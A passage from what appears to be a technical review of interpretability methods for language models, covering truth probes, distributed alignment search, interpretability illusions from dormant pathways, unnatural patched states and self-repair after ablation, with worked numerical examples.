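In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention added 9 percentage points to this gap, its MLP added 8, and the previous layer's MLP added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the increase came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. The study describes these components as suppressing the right answer.

The averages include only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive in the final layer. It also has to be near zero in layers where neither answer has much probability yet. Only the depth at which the gap appears is informative, and it can appear because the wrong answer gains probability without the right one losing any.

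Activation patching gave limited support. The researchers changed the word, the letter or both, then restored clean activations. Restoring any single attention layer recovered no more than about 5% of the logit difference. Restoring one head in Qwen's last layer moved the result 10–15% in the wrong direction, as a suppressing component would. But they patched only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt, while the logit-lens results come from prompts it got wrong. They also didn't test whether any intervention corrects the wrong answers. On the failed prompts, replacing the last layer's outputs with their averages would show whether the model then gives the right count. If it didn't, restoring the word's spelling information at the last position would show whether the count had failed to reach that position.

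### Truth probes on reworded statements

When a probe's accuracy falls, the model may have lost the information, or it may still represent it in a way the probe doesn't detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with probes that separate true statements from false ones. They added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, or negated them.

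They trained linear and non-linear probes on the state at the last token of each statement. A third method, P(True), uses the output instead. It asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. To put the changes on one scale, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(u_i | earlier tokens))

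where u_i is the i-th of the statement's N tokens.

All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple factual statements in Llama 3.1 8B, but got worse as rewording raised the statements' perplexity. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data.

The effect varies widely between models. For the non-linear probe on these statements, the slope of AUC against perplexity was −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 in Gemma 3 4B. On exam questions, both Gemma models had slightly positive slopes that were indistinguishable from zero. These slopes are hard to compare because each is measured against the model's own perplexity, so a model whose perplexity rises more gets a flatter slope for the same loss of AUC. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but the slope of −1.53 can't have been standardised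 in the usual way, since that would keep it from falling below −1 with a single predictor.

A probe trained on ordinary statements might do badly on reworded ones because the model encodes their truth along a different direction. Haller and colleagues ruled this out by training a new probe for each kind of rewording. Their probes could still miss information at earlier tokens. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best on the original statements, although a model may need more layers to interpret a misspelt one. And some of the information may be missing from the text itself, since a typo in a name or a mistranslation can change whether a statement is true.

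P(True) also declined, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to the probes. But on negated statements, the internal probes worked as well as on the originals, while P(True) got worse. The model's internal states still separated true statements from false ones, but its answers reflected that difference less accurately.

A researcher could settle the question by using the model's own later layers in place of a probe. They would choose a prompt that asks whether a statement is true and that the model answers correctly. At a layer where the probe fails, they would replace the states at all the statement's tokens with those from a misspelt version of the same length. If the model still answered correctly across many true and false statements, the misspelt states would contain usable information that the probe had missed. The patch has to come early enough that the states at the rest of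 the prompt's tokens don't already carry information from the original statement.

If accuracy fell to chance, the states would either have lost the information or hold it in a form that later layers can't use. The reverse test would insert the original statement's states into the misspelt prompt to check that the rest of the computation still works. If this restored the right answers, the failure would lie in how the model had processed the statement up to that layer.

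## Restoring only a learned part of the state

Most of the patches described so far replace a whole activation, so when a patch restores the answer, the result doesn't show which property encoded in the activation was responsible. Swapping single neurons is more selective, but models often spread one property over many neurons and use one neuron for several properties. Researchers therefore swap only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. A set of directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, defines the subspace.

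Because nobody knows in advance which directions to swap, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from the effects of the swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

### Rotate, swap and rotate back

The search starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, written as a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables. The researcher picks a base input, which the model will process, and a donor input. In a restoration test, the base would be the perturbed input and the donor would be the canonical one. The researcher uses the algorithm to compute the expected output if one variable took its value from the donor.

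The researcher then rotates both activations into new coordinates, copies the chosen coordinates from the donor, and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_donor)

where R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the chosen coordinates and zeroes the rest, and P₀ does the opposite. For a single direction v of length 1, this becomes

h_new = h_base + (v · h_donor − v · h_base) v

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses this one-direction version to study grammar.

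Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂ and h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor. If x₁ took its donor value, the answer should change to "true".

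The base state is (−0.342, 0.940) and the donor state is (0.598, 1.282). Replacing the base state's first neuron value with the donor's gives (0.598, 0.940), which sums to 1.538, so the network still outputs "false" and the hypothesis appears to fail. But rotating both states by −20° gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.598, 1.282). These values sum to 1.880, so the network outputs "true". The network stores x₁ separately, along a direction that combines both neurons.

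In a real model the right rotation is unknown, so the search starts from an arbitrary one and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

L = −Σ log p(y* | h_new)

where y* is the output that the algorithm predicts for each pair. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher normally chooses how many coordinates to swap, although a variant called Boundless DAS learns this number as well, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes. The final score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output.

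### What a high score shows

The search trains on outputs, so it should match the predictions on its training pairs. Even a single direction in a state of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 degrees of freedom, and the search keeps whatever moves the output toward the prediction. A score on new pairs is therefore much better evidence than a score on the training pairs.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They tested the hypothesis that the network first computes whether each pair matches. At the first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, while swapping groups of neurons reached at most 73%. The 100% is the best of three runs, scored on training data. More informatively, the search can fail even on its own training data. Its accuracy stayed near chance (50%) at the third layer, and at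 every layer when the hypothesis was that the network merely stores the first object.

DAS can also succeed on an untrained network, which has no learned representation to find. It gained no accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough layer contains usable directions by chance.

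A second experiment again used BERT, with pairs of words such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found 256 directions in layer 9 that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other, with 100% interchange accuracy. Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation inside that subspace and could swap the identity of a single word with 98% accuracy. Apparently, the subspace encoded the two words and later layers computed the relation between them.

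### A direction that uses a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a learned direction can control the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, which they call an interpretability illusion. The illusion combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which would affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Neither can carry information from input to output alone, but a direction halfway between them can, because swapping in the donor's value along it changes the dormant part by an amount that depends on the donor's disconnected part.

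In a version of their smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden neurons, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the output comes entirely from the third. The table shows swaps from a donor with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

| What the researcher swaps | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
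| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the donor and base differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the swap adds 2 to each of the first two. The second neuron takes a value that no input produces, and doubling it supplies the missing 4. The third neuron stays at the base's value of 1. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network carries x along this direction.

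Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the "John and Mary" task, where the answer is the name that appears only once. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained it once on the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had assigned no role in the task, and once on the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each swap after removing the part of the direction that can't affect later computation.

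| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. A complete swap would reverse the preference and score about 200%, so halving these figures makes them roughly comparable with recovery fractions.

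Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, while swapping one direction within it reduced the logit difference by almost half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The same removal had little effect on the residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. All these scores come from names and sentence templates that DAS was not trained on, so testing on new pairs doesn't reveal the problem.

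Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. An MLP's hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output. If an earlier component sends a signal past the MLP to a later one, the MLP's hidden activation will usually reflect that signal too. The MLP can also write almost any vector into the residual stream, including the one the later component responds to. The MLP therefore has both ingredients of such a direction even if it plays no part in the task. When they trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, the effect was even stronger.

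They also learned one direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Swaps along these directions changed the model's answer at many layers, while swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They proved that each swap along a direction is equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights. This could explain how Hase and colleagues edited facts in layers where causal tracing found little effect, since the edit may create a route to the new answer in a layer where the model had not stored the fact.

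### Why learned directions beat whole-state swaps

Simple geometry explains part of the table. Suppose that a score depends on the state as w · h, and that the donor and base states differ by Δ. Let c be the cosine similarity between w and Δ. Swapping the whole state changes the score by

‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ c

Swapping along a direction v changes it by (w · v)(v · Δ). This is largest when v lies halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

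‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ (1 + c)/2

Swapping only the best direction always has at least as large an effect as swapping the whole state. If c is 0.1, the effect is 5.5 times as large. If c is 0, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping the best direction still has one. Makelov and colleagues analyse this case.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), a study of this inflation, points out that even the residual direction in the table has a larger effect than the whole residual stream. The direction may well be genuine, but its score probably overstates how much the model relies on it. Measuring the size of the edit wouldn't reveal the inflation, because a swap along one direction never moves the state further than swapping the whole state.

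### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded to an earlier version of the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how a network's representations are arranged, and that a good method should be able to discover them.

Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part also rules out good directions. In the three-neuron example, the third neuron alone carries x, so (0, 0, 1) is the obvious correct direction. But part of that direction has no effect on the output, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 cancel out. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

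The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so in this example the test favours the wrong direction. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 removes the loss, but both directions then give exactly 5, so the test can't separate them. A footnote in the reply wrongly says that this rescaling would make the loss larger.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. They see reversing 4.2% of preferences as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 completes about 91.6% of these sentences correctly. Like the recovery fraction, the logit measure can turn a trivial change into a large percentage when the model barely prefers one name to begin with. They object most strongly to the experiment on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that just forces the donor's answer would pass.

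In the published version, Makelov and colleagues respond to the point about accuracy. They argue that several attention heads carry the signal about name order, so changing a single component will rarely reverse the answer, and a partial change in logits can still be important. The swap on the random MLP also suggests that the effect is real, but it is evidence against interpreting the effect as a discovery about what that MLP had learned.

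The reply and the published version of the original paper share an author, Geiger, and the two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got interchange accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a direction that works through a dormant route explains the model. Such a direction shows what later layers would do with a state they never normally receive, and many kinds of patching have this problem. But a restoration test is supposed to show what the model does with ordinary inputs, and the MLP direction is misleading for that purpose.

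There is also no agreed test for such directions. Swapping the whole component exposes them in GPT-2, where the full MLP swap fails to produce the effect. In the three-neuron example, this test works only if the researcher treats the first two neurons as the component, because swapping all three gives 5. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since no signal at that position can bypass it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does not train on the effects of swaps. It divides the activation into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, which should exclude a direction that mixes a copy of the signal with a dormant part.

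### Probe directions that barely steer

A probe's weights also define a direction, so a researcher can swap the part of the state along that direction instead of training a direction on the model's outputs. In the workshop paper *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that the probe that best predicts a property can be almost useless for changing it.

They gave Llama-2-7B prompts such as "{name} was born in 19" for 8,000 people and fitted linear probes for the birth year at layer 8. One was an ordinary least-squares probe, which is fitted only to minimise prediction error. The others were ridge probes, which are also fitted with a penalty λ on the size of their weights. They then swapped the activation along each probe's direction between people born in different decades, and measured how far the model's expected decade was from the donor's. For comparison, they also trained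 a direction with DAS. The ridge probe in the table is the one whose swaps worked best.

| Direction | Error when reading the year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Swapping along the least-squares direction left the model's error at 13.7, the same as with no swap, even though the year could be read most accurately from that direction. The DAS direction was the best for steering but the worst for reading the year.

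The cause is the weight that a probe gives to directions in which activations hardly vary. For one principal direction of the activations (a direction uncorrelated with the others), the weight is

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year in the sample, σ² is its variance and n is the number of prompts. A least-squares probe has λ = 0. Even a direction with no real relation to the year will have a small covariance by chance, typically σ/√n when the birth years have a standard deviation of 1. Its least-squares weight is then about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks. With 8,000 prompts, an irrelevant direction typically gets a weight of 0.011 if σ is 1 but 1.1 if σ is 0.01. With λ = 10,000, those weights become 0.005 and 0.00009.

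Testing the probe on new data reveals this problem in Llama, but not in a small transformer trained to track the hidden state of a simple random process. In Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on new ones. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe still predicted the state about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe on new sequences, even though swaps along the least-squares probe's direction had almost no effect.

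The swap fails partly because it is small. In Llama, the states' standard deviation along the least-squares direction is about 13 times smaller than along the ridge direction, so a swap between two people moves the state much less. A test at equal strength would show whether later layers respond to larger movements along the least-squares direction. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the 100 components with the most weight in the least-squares probe and found no direction that changed the output, but those components held only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

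The agreement between the ridge and DAS directions is encouraging, because two random directions in a space this large would be almost at right angles. But the researchers chose the ridge penalty by its effect on outputs, using the same data on which they reported the result. They argue that their Llama swaps carry little risk of activating dormant routes because they copy values that the donor's state actually has. However, the three-neuron swap also copies a value from the donor and still activates a dormant route.

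### Swapping meaning between paraphrases

The method can also be applied to a property as broad as meaning. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) took 1,400 prompts and wrote paraphrases of each, along with related and unrelated prompts. For "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase was "Which language holds official status in France?", a related question asked for the national currency, and an unrelated one asked for the longest river in South America.

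They looked for directions v in the last token's activation along which changes of meaning move the state a lot and paraphrases move it little. These are the directions with the highest values of

(vᵀ S_change v) / (vᵀ S_para v)

where each S summarises how the state moves between the original prompt and its variants. The researchers then replaced this part of the original prompt's state with the donor's, using variants they had held back, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after.

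| Donor | KL divergence across nine models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| Related question with a different meaning | 0.337–0.427 |
| Unrelated question | 0.974–0.986 |

The pattern fits the claim that this subspace carries meaning, but much of it follows from how the researchers chose the subspace. They selected directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping in a paraphrase's values barely changes the state. A fair comparison would scale the swaps to equal size. KL divergence also counts any change in the output, so it can't show that the swap transfers meaning. That would require the patched model to answer the donor's question, for instance with the euro. Swapping the rest of the state also changed the output, and in the model they plotted, the change was about as large for paraphrases as for different meanings.

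Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, revised the method to select directions by their effect on the output. They used the Fisher information matrix F, which predicts the effect of a small movement δ of the state:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

They then chose 16 directions to which the output is much more sensitive around prompts with changed meanings than around paraphrases. In seven language models, swapping in a paraphrase's values along these directions produced a mean KL divergence of 0.003, compared with 3.790 for values from a prompt with a different meaning. Swapping in the rest of the state from the same different-meaning prompts produced 2.040, so a large part of the effect lies outside the chosen subspace.

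The same study suggests that the effect on the output depends heavily on how far the state moves. Tanvir and Zhong paired paraphrases with changes of meaning that moved the whole state almost equally far. In four language models, the change of meaning had at least twice the paraphrase's effect on the output in only 6% to 24% of these pairs.

The subspaces from the two methods also hardly overlap, although both pass the swap test. The average cosine between their closest directions was 0.056 to 0.071, depending on the model, compared with about 0.053 for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. Meaning may extend over many more than 16 directions, so that each method finds a different part of it. Whatever the reason, passing the test doesn't show that a subspace is the place where the model represents meaning.

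These experiments also do not test restoration, because a paraphrase that barely changes the output leaves little to restore. Huang and colleagues' reworded policy statements would be a better test, since the rewording changed the model's rating. If copying only the meaning subspace from the original statement into the reworded one brought the rating back, the subspace would contain what the rewording had changed.

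### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, so DAS can find a variable only if the model stores it along straight directions. Models may store some properties in curved or more complicated ways, and the method works with any map that can be inverted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, a successful alignment means nothing. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

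- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

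The map's flexibility makes this result less surprising. Each input has its own state, so the map can assign each state the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. A swap then usually creates a combination of values that no input produces, and the map can send that combination to any state that gives the required output. The map can therefore perform the entire algorithm itself.

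Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. They tested Pythia language models on the two-name task, using an algorithm that checks which name is repeated. The flexible maps reached almost perfect interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training. A linear map came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

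Restricting the map to a rotation therefore means the hypothesis can fail, because a rotation has to treat every input the same way and can't choose a separate result for each combination of values. In the earlier task of comparing pairs of objects, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at the first, while flexible maps worked almost perfectly at all three. But the restriction depends on the assumption that the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring the linear results, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

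The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) combines several of these safeguards. It restricts the map to a linear subspace, counts only the effect beyond that of random subspaces, and tests whether the learned subspace transfers to other types of problem. Random subspaces are easy to beat, though, because they are not trained. A stricter test would run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, where any success must come from the search itself. Even then, a linear direction can act through a dormant route, as the one in GPT-2's MLP did with unfamiliar names, so the researcher would still need to compare its effect with that of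 swapping the whole component.

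## Unnatural states, backup routes and rival mechanisms

A patch can change a model's output and still mislead us about how the model handles ordinary inputs. The patch may create a state that no input produces, later components may change in response to the patch, or the result may also be consistent with a different mechanism.

### States that no input produces

A patched run combines activations from two inputs, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping individual coordinates can create such combinations for almost any shape a model's natural states might form.

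In their simplest case, the natural states fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take a donor at c + (r, 0) and a base at c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the donor's first coordinate into the base gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

The new state therefore lies outside the disc. The same problem arises whenever the possible values of one coordinate depend on the value of another. The only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

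Restoring a whole vector can still create an unnatural state, though it seems safer because the inserted vector comes from a real run. The vectors at all positions after a given layer form one long vector, and restoring a single position replaces only some of its coordinates. Suppose a researcher restores "table" at the position of "ble" after layer 15. The inserted vector comes from a run without "ta", but the previous position still holds "ta". In an ordinary run, a vector in that place would already have had 15 layers in which to attend to "ta".

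The proof doesn't show how often patches leave the natural range or by how much. Grant and colleagues measured this in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and Boundless DAS. They compared the patched states with the natural states they were meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than between natural states.

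Grant and colleagues point out that these measurements show that divergence is common, but not that it led to any wrong conclusions. Some of the divergence was unavoidable because an autoencoder's output only approximates its input.

### When an unnatural state does harm

A divergence is harmless if the computation in question ignores it. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

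W(h + v) = Wh

and nothing that depends on this product can change. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, however. The same v can change individual terms that cancel out in the sum, which would matter for a claim about one of those terms.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies a state as A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Each class has two kinds of natural state. They patch each B state by adding the average difference between the classes.

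| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states are now classified as A. The second kind of B reaches that classification through unit 1, which natural A states also use, while the first kind reaches it through unit 3, which is zero for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the classifications would count both as successes.

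As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. The sum then drops to zero, which they interpret as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But the check is too strict in this example. Both patched B states move to the midpoint between the two A states, so the patch that worked through unit 1 also fails. The midpoint has a sum of zero, so the network wouldn't classify it as A even though it is the average of two natural A states.

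A patch can also look harmless in one context and cause an error in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, that depends on a separate context value. With their weights, natural inputs lead to C only when this value is above 1.25. After the patch to the first kind of B, any value above 0.75 is enough. Tests with context values below 0.75 would not reveal the change. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and repeating each test in varied contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can check every context.

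### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the divergence during training. For each swap, they look for natural states that already have the values the patched state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target t. They then add a penalty to the DAS loss:

L = ½‖h_new − t‖² − ½ cos(h_new, t)

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

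A second version applies the penalty only within the learned subspaces and doesn't train on outputs. On an artificial task with ten classes, it reduced the distance from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes they weren't trained on. Across these runs, the distance on the training classes explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other classes.

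The target is still an average, so it may not be a natural state. Grant and colleagues also note that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out. The penalty adjusts a learned map, so it doesn't help when a restoration copies a whole vector. A researcher could instead choose a donor that fits its surroundings better. For "ta" plus "ble", the state for "table" could come from a run on "The ta table is made of", where "table" has already attended to "ta", although that prompt is no longer the canonical input.

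### How later components hide a loss

The effect of a patch also depends on how later components respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They measured each layer's direct effect and ablation effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the top answer's logit if nothing else changes. The ablation effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with one from another prompt.

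For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they may need. In the examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, reduced it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

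Compensation on this scale can make an important component look unnecessary. Suppose component A adds 1 to the answer's logit, and later components restore 70% of that when A is removed. Component B adds 0.5, and nothing compensates for its loss. Removing A then lowers the answer's logit by 0.3 and removing B lowers it by 0.5, so B ranks higher in the test even though A contributes twice as much in the normal run. As in the earlier max example, a model can use a component and still do well without it. Compensation can also make a restoration look weaker, since components that reduce the top answer's logit may reduce it more once the patch has raised it.

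Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

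Part of this repair doesn't require any later component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as only a rough guide. They advise against setting a head's output to zero because doing so can change the length of the stream especially strongly. Some self-repair may therefore be a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates.

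Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7x, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a fixed list of backups would be hard to draw up.

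### Backup components or existing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda doubted. It proposes that the components that seem to compensate for a removed signal already oppose that signal in the intact model, and that the ablation takes away what they were opposing.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values on the line between their activations on a statement and on its opposite:

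a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the difference between them. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. For each of 81 later directions, they then measured the contribution to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

If γ is negative, the direction supports the original verdict more, or opposes it less, as the main neurons lose their signal. A backup that switched on only after a serious loss would produce a flat line and then a jump. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 directions, and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91 across models).

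The smooth response is good evidence against a sudden switch. But a negative slope could mean either that a component opposes the answer less after damage, or that it already supported the answer in the intact model and gradually supports it more. The 52 directions are also weak evidence of how common such components are overall, because the researchers studied only one main task and chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth.

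The formula for a(λ) also shows why zero isn't a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the neuron's value on the false statement.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how compensation changes with model size. They removed the heads that copy the answer's name in the "John and Mary" task. In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in all other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and the final normalisation for the rest.

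They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The table shows the smallest and largest.

| Model | Contribution removed | Repaired | Net loss at the output | Suppression in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 (a small gain) | 1.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

An ablation test would make these heads look unimportant in the small model, but it would capture about three quarters of their contribution in the large one. One reason is that the small model has much more suppression to release. The OPT models showed a similar trend. This is encouraging for ablation tests on larger models, but the trend may not hold for other tasks. McGrath and colleagues found their 70% recovery in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall.

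Undamaged models also make such corrections. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, while the outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

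If a researcher restores only one layer's output, the next layer may remove some of it, so recovery could be low even when the restored output contains useful content. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the model used in many of the best-known patching experiments, so results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models in this respect.

To check whether backups are hiding a component's necessity, a researcher can remove it together with its suspected backups, or remove it while holding later components at their normal values. Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their normal values and found that these heads' responses still protected the answer at every model size. But these tests cover only the backups that the researcher has thought to include. Holding later components at their normal values also creates another mixture of states that the model would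 not produce by itself.

### Many explanations for one network

Even without unnatural states or compensation, several explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Different algorithms can do this, for example:

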